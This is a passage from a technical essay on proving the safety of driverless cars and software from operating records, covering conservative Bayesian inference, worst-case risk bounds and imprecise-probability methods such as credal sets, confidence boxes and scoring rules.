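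Assessors want to count the earlier evidence because the operating record alone takes too long to support a strict target. Regulators already rely on earlier evidence. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) reports that Western aviation regulators ask for proof that the developers followed high-quality practices, but not for a probability of failure from software design faults. The British nuclear regulator asks for two "legs" of evidence, one about how well the developers built the system and one from independent checks, including statistical testing.

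*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) discusses a possible source of earlier evidence for driverless cars. Engineers cannot verify learned driving software as they verify conventional software, but many cars also have a simpler safety system that can stop the car. If that system does not depend on machine learning, engineers can check it by established methods. The share of similarly checked systems that later proved free of dangerous faults then gives a starting point for confidence in this one.

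A falling rate of disengagements, in which a human safety driver takes over from the software, is less reliable evidence of safety. Safety drivers sometimes intervene needlessly and sometimes miss dangers that, by luck, cause no harm. They may also become less attentive as the software improves, which lowers the rate without making the car safer. Zhao and colleagues add that a long downward trend does not show that the latest update is safe, because that update may have reversed the trend.

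### What a convenient prior assumes

An assessor can combine the two kinds of evidence using Bayes' theorem. The assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates that expresses their beliefs before seeing the operating record. They then multiply the probability of each possible rate x by the chance that a car with that rate would produce the record, which is (1 − x)ⁿ for n failure-free miles. Rescaling these products so that they total one gives the posterior, which expresses the assessor's updated beliefs.

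Few assessors could justify a specific prior distribution over all possible rates, so many choose a standard one. The uniform prior treats all rates as equally plausible and gives the same result as the classical calculation: a fleet must drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than the 2013 human rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. Switching to the Jeffreys prior, another convention, which some official guidance suggests and which gives more weight to rates near zero and one, lowers the requirement by about 100 million miles, to about 176 million.

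Even the uniform prior is less cautious than it looks. It assigns a 50% probability to the car killing someone on more than half of its miles, but a few miles without a death effectively rule out such high rates. The rates that matter after that are close to the limit, and the uniform prior assigns the same probability to a rate between zero and 10⁻⁸ as to one between 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁸. A regulator who suspects that most new cars are slightly too dangerous would not accept that.

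*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) shows how much a prior's hidden assumptions can matter. Its example is on-demand software that must have a 99% chance of handling its next 46 demands correctly. With a uniform prior, 4,602 failure-free demands are enough. Salako and Muhammad then keep only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of failure rate: below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. The least favourable prior with the same three probabilities requires 46,861 failure-free demands. The tenfold difference comes entirely from how the uniform prior spreads belief within the three ranges.

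### Conservative Bayesian inference step by step

In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor starts with a few beliefs that the evidence can support, instead of a complete prior distribution. In the main example from Zhao and colleagues, the assessor is 90% confident that a car's fatality rate is at most 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per mile, a hundredth of the human rate. The assessor is also certain that the rate is at least 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, because a tyre can burst on a motorway however good the software is.

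Infinitely many priors satisfy these two beliefs, because the 90% can be distributed in any way between the floor and the target, and the remaining 10% in any way above the target. The assessor updates each of these priors on the operating record and reports the lowest resulting probability that the rate is within the required limit.

Nobody has to try the priors one by one, since Zhao and colleagues proved that the lowest probability always comes from a prior with all its belief at just two rates. For a clean record, the 90% sits exactly at the target, which is the worst that a good car can be. The 10% sits just above the limit, because a car there is too dangerous but has the best chance of a clean record. If θ is the prior confidence, ε the target and p the limit, the worst-case confidence after n clean miles is

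θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

The odds that the car is good start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence, so the record has to be 19/9, or about 2.1, times as probable for the good car as for the bad one. The ratio of the two probabilities is close to e^((p − ε)n). With p at the human rate, it reaches 2.1 after 69 million miles, a quarter of the classical distance.

The reduction in required distance depends on the strength of the prior belief. If the assessor is 10% confident that the target is met, the required distance is 476 million miles, well above the classical figure. By the same formula, the two methods give roughly the same distance at a prior confidence of 50%.

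No clean record, however long, justifies a claim that the rate is below the target, because the whole 90% may lie exactly at the target. To make that claim, an assessor has to state and defend a further belief about even lower rates.

If the fleet completes its 69 million miles without a fatality and then kills someone, the worst-case confidence falls from 95% to about two in a million. This happens because the least favourable prior now puts the 90% probability at the floor of 10⁻¹⁵, where a death is almost impossible.

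For a stricter limit of 4.12 × 10⁻⁹, Zhao and colleagues calculate that a record with one fatality must be 3.88 billion miles long, compared with 1.15 billion under a uniform prior. Much of the increase comes from the floor, which had no effect on the clean record. If the assessor could justify a floor of 10⁻¹² instead of 10⁻¹⁵, the formula would give about 2.2 billion miles, but few people have firm views about the difference between those two floors.

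### Caution that produces optimism

An assessor who tries to be cautious can still be too optimistic if they don't work out the worst case for the question at hand. Zhao and colleagues found that this happens when an assessor uses the least favourable prior for one question to answer another.

Suppose a regulator is only 10% confident that the fleet meets the target, and the fleet then drives 200 million miles without a fatality. The regulator first calculates the highest expected fatality rate. The worst-case prior for this calculation puts the remaining 90% of the probability at about 1.06 × 10⁻⁸ per mile, because a higher rate, though more dangerous, would fit the clean record less well. If the regulator then uses the same prior to assess whether the rate is within the limit of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, the result is 100% confidence, since both rates in the prior are below the limit. The correct worst-case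 prior for this second question puts the 90% just above the limit, which gives 49% confidence.

Restarting a test after a failure can mislead in a similar way. Engineers who correct the software and count again from zero discard the failure along with the earlier successes, so the test is less strict than it looks. Salako and Muhammad cite work by Bev Littlewood and David Wright, who showed that it is more conservative to keep both and assume that the correction changed nothing. In the example with the uniform prior, if the software fails on its tenth demand, restarting the count leads to acceptance after 4,612 demands in all, whereas keeping the failure in the record requires 9,229.

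A company that calls its prior conservative therefore also has to say which question it is conservative for.

### How doubt dominates the risk of the next use

An assessor can ask for the probability of an accident on the next use, instead of asking how confident to be in a limit. The first question arose informally at Sizewell B. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) recounts that the plant's protection software was originally supposed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this, and the regulators eventually accepted a claim of one in 1,000, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software. At one stage, some of the reasoning seemed to be that anyone reasonably confident of one in 10,000 could treat one in 1,000 as certain.

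Bishop and colleagues worked out when that would be justified. Suppose an expert has a doubt x that the failure probability is at most y. In the worst case, a system that breaks the claim fails every time, so the probability of failure on the next demand could be as high as

x + y − xy.

For this to be no more than one in 1,000 when y is one in 10,000, the expert must be at least 99.91% confident in the stronger claim, which is much more than "reasonably confident".

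Most people would think it too pessimistic to suppose that a system fails every time if its safety claim is wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, therefore let the assessor name a worst plausible failure probability. If the claimed limit q_L holds with probability p_L, and the failure probability is otherwise at most q_H, the probability of an accident on the next use is at most

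p_L q_L + (1 − p_L) q_H.

Suppose an assessor is 99% confident that a new aircraft type meets its claimed limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight, and is sure that the probability is no worse than 10⁻³ if the claim is wrong. The first term is 0.99 × 10⁻⁹ and the second is 0.01 × 10⁻³, or 10⁻⁵. The total is within a hundredth of a per cent of 10⁻⁵, or about 10,000 times the claimed limit.

Almost all of this bound comes from the 1% doubt. If the engineers strengthened the claim to 10⁻¹² with the same confidence, the bound would stay at 10⁻⁵, whereas halving the doubt would halve the bound. Bringing it down to 2 × 10⁻⁹ would require a doubt of one in a million, and it is hard to imagine evidence about a complex design that could justify so little doubt. Bishop and colleagues point to the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases where careful safety assessments proved badly wrong.

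A more promising way to lower the bound is to add a fallback claim in case the main claim is wrong. Suppose the aircraft has a second layer of protection, and the assessor is 90% confident that the accident probability stays below 10⁻⁶ per flight even if the main claim fails. The worst value of 10⁻³ then applies only if both claims are wrong, which has a probability of 0.1%. The bound falls tenfold, to about 10⁻⁶, a reduction that no strengthening of the main claim could achieve.

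The bound of 10⁻⁵ is the highest average accident probability that the assessor's stated beliefs allow, and it is the relevant figure for deciding whether to let passengers board. The aircraft's actual accident probability is fixed and may well be below 10⁻⁹, so the bound is not a prediction that one flight in 100,000 will crash.

### How failure-free use lowers the bound

Each use without an accident makes high failure probabilities less credible. Bishop and colleagues give the example of an assessor who starts with 80% confidence that the failure probability is at most 10⁻⁵ per use and sets no upper limit on it for the other 20%. The table shows the worst-case probability of failure on the next use, calculated with the formula that Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues derived in 2011.

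| Uses without a failure | Bound on the probability of failure at the next use |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 8 × 10⁻³ |
| 100 | 8.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1,000 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10,000 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 100,000 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |

About 1,000 failure-free uses bring the bound to 10⁻⁴. The first few matter most, because they rule out a system that fails nearly every time. After n such uses, the worst case is a failure probability of roughly 1/n, which is high enough to be dangerous but low enough that the system may not have failed yet. The assessor must therefore recalculate the worst case as the record grows. Keeping the original worst case would be another example of misplaced caution, because the record would soon make it implausible and the bound would fall too fast.

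The bound approaches 10⁻⁵ but never goes below it, for the same reason that a clean record could not beat the target in the driverless example. This can be too pessimistic. An assessor who has seen a very simple program and a formal proof of its correctness might believe it has no faults. If the assessor gives that possibility even a small probability, the bound can fall towards zero as failure-free uses accumulate. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues think experts would find such a belief easier to defend than a precise opinion about whether a complex system fails once in a million or once in ten million uses.

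Companies often release a new system in small numbers first, and the same mathematics can help them decide how quickly to expand. Bishop and colleagues called this "confidence bootstrapping" in a 2022 paper. The method estimates how likely the fleet is to complete a stated amount of future driving without an accident, which is a more modest goal than estimating the failure rate. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a car's self-driving functions have no fault that could cause an accident. After a long clean record, the worst-case probability that the fleet will drive the same distance again without such an accident is about 97%. Littlewood and Strigini's formula for an observer with no prior opinion gave 50%.

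If a regulator accepts 97%, the company may double its total mileage before the next review. A larger fleet covers that distance sooner, so a company that keeps adding cars must return for review more often or slow its growth. Limiting mileage between reviews limits the risk at each stage if the initial 90% was justified. If it was not, the people sharing the road with the first cars are exposed to the error while the company collects the evidence that might reveal it.

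### Reusing evidence after a change

The driverless car company wants to count its old miles as evidence of safety when it moves to a new city or updates its software. Zhao and colleagues treat the fatality rates before and after the change as two unknown numbers and add an assessor's belief about how they are related. For example, the assessor might be 99% confident that the new city is no more dangerous for the cars than the old one.

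Suppose the fleet has driven 69 million clean miles in the old city, enough for 95% confidence there. If the assessor is certain that the new city is no worse, no further testing is necessary. If the assessor is 99% confident that it is no worse, the fleet needs about 19 million clean miles in the new city. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, more than twice the old city's 69 million.

The helpful evidence leaves the company worse off because the assessor has a weaker belief about the new city. The assessor was 90% confident that the cars met a very strict target in the old city, but believes only that things have probably not got worse in the new one. A company with independent grounds for believing that the cars meet the target in the new city would do better to state them.

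The remaining doubt also means that, beyond a certain point, more clean miles in the old city increase the number of miles the fleet must drive in the new one. The assessor has not excluded the possibility that the cars are almost perfectly safe in the old city but slightly too dangerous in the new one, and clean miles in the old city fit this possibility very well.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, August 2026) presents a framework that adds a direct belief about the new conditions. Its example is a car that operates in one city, first in winter and then in summer, with unchanged software. The assessor is 80% confident that the car fails in at most one in 10,000 scenarios in winter, and equally confident of the same limit in summer. The assessor is also 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter, because difficult scenarios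 make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. The claim being assessed is that the car fails in at most one in 1,000 summer scenarios.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report a worst-case confidence of 84.4% from 200 failure-free summer scenarios alone. Adding 1,000 earlier failure-free winter scenarios raises it to 89.9%. They estimate that the winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones, so the older evidence is still useful, but each older scenario adds much less than a new one.

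The reported confidence levels appear too high to be true worst cases. Priors that satisfy all three beliefs can give about 83% confidence without the winter record and 85% with it. In the second case, the prior gives a 10% probability to a car that never fails in winter but slightly exceeds the limit in summer. The winter evidence then adds about two percentage points instead of five and a half. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues omit the proof of their theorem, so the source of the difference is unclear.

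The example also concerns a favourable change. A company that has tested in summer and wants to operate in winter has no similar reason to believe that the new conditions will be at least as safe. Even when the change seems favourable, the share of difficult scenarios is only indirect evidence of how often the car will fail. Summer may bring less rain but more cyclists, and a car that handles rain well and cyclists badly could fail more often.

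### The frequentist objection

A frequentist can accept this mathematics and still object to the result, because the 95% is a degree of belief and the method doesn't guarantee how often such beliefs will be wrong. A car just over the limit of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ has only a 5% chance of passing the classical test of 275 million miles, whatever anyone believed beforehand. The same car has a 47% chance of passing a test of 69 million clean miles, the distance that was enough with 90% prior confidence.

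Bayesians reply that the classical test does not limit the share of dangerous car types among those that pass, as the example of the thousand companies showed. Suppose each car type submitted to the regulator is either exactly at the strict target or just over the limit. The table shows the share of dangerous types among those that pass.

| Types that meet the target | Dangerous types among those passing 69 million miles | Dangerous types among those passing 275 million miles |
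|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 32% | 5% |
| 10% | 81% | 32% |

If 90% of the types really meet the target, 5% of those that pass the shorter test are dangerous, which matches the method's result. More generally, whenever 90% meet the target, the actual distribution of fatality rates among the car types is one of the priors the assessor considered, so the worst-case result applies to it as a frequency. No more than about 5% of the types that pass will exceed the limit, whatever the rates of the other 10% are.

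Conservative Bayesian inference therefore has a frequentist error rate, but only if the prior beliefs are right often enough. When assessors say they are 90% confident that systems meet a target, at least 90% of those systems must meet it. The lower rows of the table show what happens when assessors' forecasts are not calibrated in this way.

Interviewing experts more carefully cannot guarantee that their probabilities will be well calibrated. In their 2026 study of operating data, Salako and Muhammad recommend using formal methods to turn expert judgement into probabilities, as American nuclear risk assessments have done. They say these methods make the judgements more transparent and less prone to bias, but do not uncover a prior that objectively exists. If experts could defend several values, Salako and Muhammad advise checking whether the conclusion changes depending on which is used.

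Bishop and colleagues propose that companies and regulators study how often past safety claims have been wrong, and how badly. Frequentists could then count the errors in that record. If it showed, for example, that one in twenty certified systems had a serious design fault, a stated doubt of 1% would be hard to defend.

A history of this kind is much better for exposing overconfidence than for confirming that a very strict target was met. To show with 95% confidence that a single past car type met the target of 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰, a regulator would need about 27.5 billion clean miles from it. There have been few driverless car types, and none has driven nearly that far. Regulators therefore cannot use any existing record to check the 90% belief that reduces the test to 69 million miles.

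A regulator can still see how much that belief influences the company's claim by asking for the classical bound as well. After 69 million clean miles, the 95% upper bound is 4.3 × 10⁻⁸ per mile, four times the limit. The difference between this bound and the company's claim has to come from the design evidence, and the regulator can then examine whether that evidence is strong enough to justify the difference.

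## Sets of probabilities and whether they can be read as frequencies

In conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor considers many priors but reports only the least favourable conclusion. The assessor could instead report a range of probabilities. For example, the driverless-car company might say that the probability of a fatal crash is between 0.3 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁸ per mile, without treating any value in that range as more likely than another. A frequentist will find a range harder to judge than a single number, because a wide enough range will be correct whatever the crash rate turns out to be.

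### Credal sets

Caprio, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Regions Are Imprecise Highest Density Regions*, write the lower and upper probabilities of an event A, its smallest and largest probabilities under the distributions P in a credal set, as

L(A) = inf P(A), U(A) = sup P(A).

Suppose two analysts give different probability distributions for what happens when a car has to make an emergency stop. The company has no reason to prefer either analyst, so it uses the credal set that contains both distributions and every mixture of them.

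| Outcome | Analyst 1 | Analyst 2 | Lower probability | Upper probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops in time | 90% | 94% | 90% | 94% |
| Minor collision | 8% | 1% | 1% | 8% |
| Serious collision | 2% | 5% | 2% | 5% |
| Any collision | 10% | 6% | 6% | 10% |

The upper probabilities of a minor and a serious collision add up to 13%, but the upper probability of any collision is only 10%, because no distribution in the set gives both outcomes their highest values at once. Similarly, the lower probabilities of the two outcomes add up to only 3%, while the lower probability of any collision is 6%. The upper probability of an event is one minus the lower probability that it doesn't happen, or U(A) = 1 − L(not A), so the lower probability of stopping in time is 90%.

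Another way to build a credal set is to start with one trusted distribution P and allow for a share ε of something unknown. Caprio, Sultana and colleagues (2024), in *Credal Learning Theory*, describe this contamination model, which contains every distribution of the form

(1 − ε)P + εQ,

where Q can be any distribution at all. If P gives an accident a probability of y, its upper probability is (1 − ε)y + ε, or ε + y − εy. This is the same as the worst-case bound that Bishop and colleagues derived for an expert with a doubt of ε.

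### Probability boxes and confidence boxes

A probability box is a credal set for a numerical quantity, such as a stopping distance or a failure rate. A cumulative curve gives the probability that the quantity is at most x, for every x. The box has two such curves as its edges and contains every distribution whose curve lies between them.

Teaching slides from SIPTA (2014), a society for research on imprecise probability, explain that imprecise measurements can produce such a box. Suppose that engineers test a car's brakes five times and can only say that the stopping distances were 20–22, 21–24, 23–25, 24–27 and 26–29 metres. The car certainly stopped within 25 metres in three tests and may have done so in a fourth, so the share of tests in which it did is between 60% and 80%. Repeating this calculation for every distance gives the two edges of the box.

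Scott Ferson, Michael Balch and colleagues developed a version for unknown parameters, called a confidence box, which gives a confidence bound at any level. For k failures in n independent trials, its edges are the distributions Beta(k, n − k + 1) and Beta(k + 1, n − k), which belong to the beta family, a standard family on the range from zero to one.

For zero failures in 1,000 trials, the lower edge puts everything at a failure rate of exactly zero. The upper edge is Beta(1, 1000), whose cumulative curve is

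G(p) = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰.

This curve reaches 95% when (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.003. The classical zero-failure bound comes from the same equation, so the confidence box gives the same upper bound of about three failures in 1,000. The box also gives a range of confidence for other claims.

| Claim about the failure rate | Lowest confidence | Highest confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At most 3 in 1,000 | 95% | 100% |
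| At most 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 100% |
| More than 1 in 1,000 | 0% | 37% |
| Exactly zero | 0% | 100% |

The last row shows that 1,000 successes neither support nor undermine the claim that the software has no faults. A Bayesian would replace the box with a single curve inside it, with a 95% point of about 0.0030 under a uniform prior or 0.0019 under a Jeffreys prior. The curve gives a single probability for every claim, but that probability can be high for a false claim, a problem known as false confidence.

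If one of the 1,000 trials fails, the edges become Beta(1, 1000) and Beta(2, 999). The old upper edge is now the lower edge, and the 95% upper bound rises to about 0.0047.

The 95% upper bound on the failure rate has at least 95% coverage, whatever the true rate is. According to *Valid and efficient imprecise-probabilistic inference with partial priors, I. First results* (Martin, 2022), a suitably calibrated imprecise probability underlies every statistical procedure that controls its error rate.

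Martin also argues that frequentist inference, which people usually describe as having no prior, is better understood as allowing every prior. If a procedure is wrong at most 5% of the time at each possible failure rate, it is also wrong at most 5% of the time on average under any prior, because a prior is a weighted mixture of those rates. This is why about 95% of the bounds in the invented industry of a thousand companies were true, even though most of the bounds from clean records were false.

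### One frequency that the set should contain

A confidence box assumes that the software has a single, fixed failure rate. A range of probabilities is then right if it contains the true frequency, and its width represents epistemic uncertainty. *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (Javanmardi, Waegeman and colleagues, 2025) calls a credal set valid if it contains the true distribution, but adds that assuming validity is unrealistic in practice.

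A confidence box comes with a proof of how often its bounds will contain the true value. If the company's engineers choose the range 0.3 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁸ by judgement, no theorem limits how often ranges chosen this way will miss the true rate.

### A frequency that never settles

The range can instead describe the frequency itself. The overall rate for the fleet that alternated between hard and easy conditions swung forever between 1.5 and about 1.67 fatal crashes per hundred million miles, and so had no limit. Hájek counts such cases against frequentism. Fröhlich, Derr and Williamson (2023), in *Strictly Frequentist Imprecise Probability*, reply that such a fleet has a set of probabilities instead of a single one.

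Fröhlich and colleagues use the set of cluster points of the relative frequencies, which are the values that the running frequency keeps coming arbitrarily close to, however long the sequence continues. For the fleet, these are all the values from 1.5 to 1.67. The lower and upper probabilities are the ends of that range, and if the frequency settles, the range shrinks to a single number. They prove that these sets obey the usual rules for lower and upper probabilities. They also show how to construct a sequence with any given set of cluster points if the number of possible outcomes is finite.

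They treat convergence as an idealisation of approximate stability and divergence as an idealisation of instability. They cite evidence that frequencies in some real processes keep fluctuating over very long periods. Their position resembles Steeger's use of limits as approximations.

Peter Walley and Terrence Fine had proposed a frequentist theory of lower probability in 1982. *Statistical inference with belief functions* (2026) gives their estimator, which is the lowest running frequency in the later part of the record:

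min { rⱼ(A) : k(n) ≤ j ≤ n }.

Here rⱼ(A) is the relative frequency of event A after j trials, and the starting point k(n) increases without limit as the record grows. If k(n) is a tenth of n, the estimate for the alternating fleet approaches 1.5, while the highest running frequency over the same part of the record approaches 1.67.

The estimator works poorly for rare failures because the running frequency also varies by chance. Suppose a fleet with a constant rate of one fatal crash per hundred million miles drives 300 million miles and has fatal crashes at 80, 150 and 290 million miles. After the first crash, its running rate varies between 0.67 and 1.33 per hundred million miles. An analyst could mistake this variation for an unstable underlying rate.

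The range of a long-run average can also exclude the rate that matters to a passenger. The alternating fleet's rate is always either one or two per hundred million miles, both outside the average's range of 1.5 to 1.67. *Data Models With Two Manifestations of Imprecision* (Fröhlich and Williamson, 2024) examines what it means for data to come from a set of distributions. In one of its models, each outcome has a precise probability that may change from one trial to the next, and the set contains all of these probabilities. For the fleet, the set contains the two rates, and their mixtures cover the range between them. A company that publishes a range therefore has to say whether it describes individual journeys or the overall average.

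### A range with no frequency behind it

Some ranges express a refusal to assign a probability. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty in 1921. For example, there is no obvious reference class for whether someone will find a way to take control of the company's cars remotely next year, so the company might use the range from 0 to 1, or from 0 to 0.25 after examining its defences.

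The range then serves as a guide for decisions. For each option, a cautious company finds the worst expected result under any probability in the range, and it chooses the option for which that result is least bad. Whether or not an attack succeeds next year, the outcome would not show that a range from 0 to 0.25 was wrong.

| Reading | What "1 to 2 fatal crashes per hundred million miles" means | What would show it to be wrong |
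|---|---|---|
| One true frequency | The fleet has a fixed rate somewhere in this range | A true rate outside the range |
| Unsettled frequency | The running rate keeps moving between 1 and 2 | A running rate that settles, or that keeps leaving the range |
| No frequency | The company will not choose between these values when it makes decisions | No count of crashes, only better reasons for another range |

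Researchers do not always say which meaning they intend. In *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, Fröhlich and Williamson (2024) give the example of a 2021 paper by Shengjia Zhao and Stefano Ermon. In that paper, the probability may vary over time, but the width of the interval represents the forecaster's ignorance of the true value.

### The range that nothing can refute

A frequentist who accepts either of the first two readings in the table still has to judge how good a range is. Calibration seems the natural standard, but it leads to an awkward argument:

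1. A calibrated range agrees with the observed frequencies, so a range fails only if a frequency falls outside it.
2. Every frequency lies between 0 and 1.
3. The range from 0 to 1 therefore never fails, although it contains no information.
4. So calibration alone cannot distinguish an informative range from an empty one.

The argument also applies, less strongly, to any range wider than necessary. In an example from *Credal Learning Theory*, the highest probabilities that four sets of training data give to three outcomes are 40%, 80% and 60%. The method rescales these to upper limits of 50%, 100% and 75%, which leaves each single outcome with a lower probability of zero. Caprio and colleagues consider it plausible that the distribution behind the next set of data lies within these limits, partly because the limits are not too strict. That is a fair argument for the set's validity, but such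 loose limits also make the set less useful.

Single-number forecasts can also be well calibrated but uninformative. Suppose half the pedestrians near a car have a 2% chance of stepping off the kerb and the other half an 18% chance. Software that gives every pedestrian 10% is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell the two groups apart. Statisticians address this with a proper scoring rule, a penalty that a forecaster minimises on average by reporting honest probabilities. The best known is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as one if the event happens and zero if it does not. Lower scores are better. The uninformative software averages 0.090, while software that gives the correct 2% and 18% averages 0.084. A similar score for ranges would solve the problem.

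### Scores for ranges

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, tried to extend the Brier score to forecasts that give a range of probabilities from p to q. In their first version, the penalty is (1 − q)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't, so the forecaster is always scored on the more favourable end of the range. A forecast of 0 to 1 then has a penalty of zero whatever happens, which is lower than the penalty for any range that includes neither 0 nor 1.

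If we remedy this by adding a penalty of q − p for width, a forecaster who holds the range from 0.25 to 0.75 would do better to report a precise 0.5. The range scores 1/16 + 1/2, or 9/16, whatever happens, while the single forecast scores only 1/4.

Seidenfeld and colleagues proved that adjusting the penalty can't fix this. No continuous, single-number score gives every forecaster a strict incentive to report their true range. Because any such score must also work for single-number forecasts, some ranges will have a different forecast that scores at least as well whether or not the event happens. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) reviews several related impossibility results.

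Their way around the theorem is to score the two ends separately. For a reported lower end x, the penalty is (1 − x)² if the event happens and 1 + x² if it doesn't. Suppose a cautious forecaster believes that the probability is between 0.1 and 0.3. For any positive x, the average penalty is highest if the true probability is 0.1, when it equals

(1 − x)² + 1.8x.

This worst case is smallest at x = 0.1, so the forecaster has a reason to report the true lower end. A similar penalty works for the upper end. The forecaster must minimise one penalty first and use the other only to break ties. Adding the two would give a forecaster who knows nothing about the event a total penalty of 2 for honestly reporting 0 to 1, but only 1.5 for reporting 0.5.

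We can also recover a forecaster's set of probabilities by finding out which single-number forecasts they would accept. *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2025) shows that how much this reveals depends on how the forecaster makes decisions. A forecaster who accepts any forecast that is best under at least one probability in their set reveals the whole set, while one who guards against the worst case reveals only one point. Under the Brier score, that point is the member of the set closest to 0.5, so a forecaster whose range is 0.1 to 0.3 reports 0.3.

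These methods can reveal what a forecaster believes, but not whether the belief is right. *Evaluating imprecise forecasts* (Konek, 2023) proposes scores that average two kinds of error, making false judgements and failing to make true ones. A forecast of the whole range from 0 to 1 avoids the first kind entirely but has the largest possible error of the second kind. The data do not determine how much weight each kind should get, and a regulator would presumably give false reassurance much more weight than the developer of an app for airline passengers would.

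### How a good score and good calibration come apart

Fröhlich and Williamson think earlier attempts failed because they judged ranges in isolation. They score a range by how well the decisions it leads to turn out in the worst case across the set of distributions that generates the data.

Suppose a car has to decide whether to brake for a pedestrian at the kerb. Braking always incurs a loss of 1. Driving on incurs a loss of 1,000 if the pedestrian steps out and none otherwise. The true probabilities of stepping out range from 0 to 0.0005. A car that uses this range and minimises its worst-case expected loss drives on, because that loss is at most 0.5. If it used the range from 0 to 1 instead, it would brake for every pedestrian and lose 1 each time. The range from 0 to 1 always contains the true frequency, but using it at least doubles the expected loss.

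To define calibration, they imagine that the forecaster also insures the car against losses from its decisions. The premium is the highest expected loss that the forecaster's range allows. A forecast is calibrated if the insurer breaks even on average in the worst case, and sub-calibrated if the insurer never loses money on average. Both forecasts in the example are calibrated, so only the score distinguishes them. The premium is 0.5 for driving on under the informative forecast and 1 for braking under the empty one.

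The result changes if the car cannot brake. The insurer with the empty range then charges 1,000 per pedestrian against a worst expected cost of 0.5. The forecast is no longer calibrated, because the insurer makes a large profit, but it is still sub-calibrated. Fröhlich and Williamson prove that any range containing the true one is sub-calibrated, and that only the true range is calibrated for every possible decision problem.

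The second theorem partly answers the argument about the empty range. Strict calibration, checked over enough different decisions, detects unnecessary width. But applying it requires knowing the worst average cost that the true set allows, and an operating record contains only the costs that occurred. A regulator with that record can check whether the insurer has lost money, but a profit may only reflect favorable conditions.

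An experiment on US census data shows that the extra caution can lead to higher losses. Fröhlich and Williamson predicted whether people had jobs, treating each of the 50 states as a separate source of data. One method trained a simple model for each state and used all 50 predictions as a set. Other methods each trained a single model to do well in the worst state. The set was sub-calibrated in almost all of the tests, while the losses expected under the single models were sometimes far below the actual losses. But when the loss was 0.7 for wrongly predicting that someone had no job and 0.3 for the opposite mistake, the set led to an average loss of 0.127 in its worst state, compared with 0.105 for the best single model. Fröhlich and Williamson aimed to show that such differences can occur, not how common they are.

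### Estimating and testing a set

A set of probabilities has a clear empirical meaning only if data can reveal it. *Empirical Interpretation of Imprecise Probabilities* (Cattaneo, 2017) concludes that this is possible only in very limited settings. Its example is a long row of bags of black and white marbles. The share of black marbles varies from bag to bag within a fixed interval, and someone draws one marble from each bag.

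Suppose the share of black marbles is either 20% or 40%, and a coin toss decides which for each bag. The draws then look like draws from bags that all contain 30%. No amount of data can distinguish an interval of 20% to 40% from a single probability of 30%, unless the bags have labels to sort them by. Journeys are similar, since each happens only once. A company can find out that its crash rate differs between wet and dry roads because it can sort its journeys by weather, but it can't detect a difference between kinds of journey that it has no way to tell apart.

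Even without labels, data can show that an interval is too narrow or in the wrong place. Suppose the software gives a probability of between 8% and 12% that a pedestrian will step off the kerb on each of 10,000 independent occasions. If pedestrians step off on 1,400 of them, chance cannot plausibly explain the excess over 1,200, so a statistician would reject the interval. If they step off on 1,000, the data are consistent with the interval, but also with every wider interval that contains it.

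In 2023, Thomas Mortier, Willem Waegeman and colleagues proposed a more general test for sets of forecasts from several classifiers. It tests the hypothesis that some weighted mixture of the forecasts is calibrated. Adding another classifier makes more mixtures available, so it can make the hypothesis easier to satisfy but not harder.

Such tests are weak when failures are rare. At the company's stated range of 0.3 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁸ per mile, a fleet would average between 0.9 and 6 fatal crashes in 300 million miles. A record with no crashes cannot refute the range, because it has a 41% chance of occurring at the lower end. At the upper end, the chance of 11 or more crashes is about 4%, so a test at the 5% level rejects the range only if there are at least 11. If the true rate is 3 × 10⁻⁸, which is 50% above the company's upper limit, the test has only about a 29% chance of detecting the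 error.

Javanmardi and colleagues use data in which the true distribution is known for each case, so they don't have to assume that their credal sets are valid. For images, researchers can approximate that distribution by asking many people to label the same picture, but nobody can repeat the same mile of traffic thousands of times to measure how often it ends in a death.

### The objection that ranges have no operational meaning

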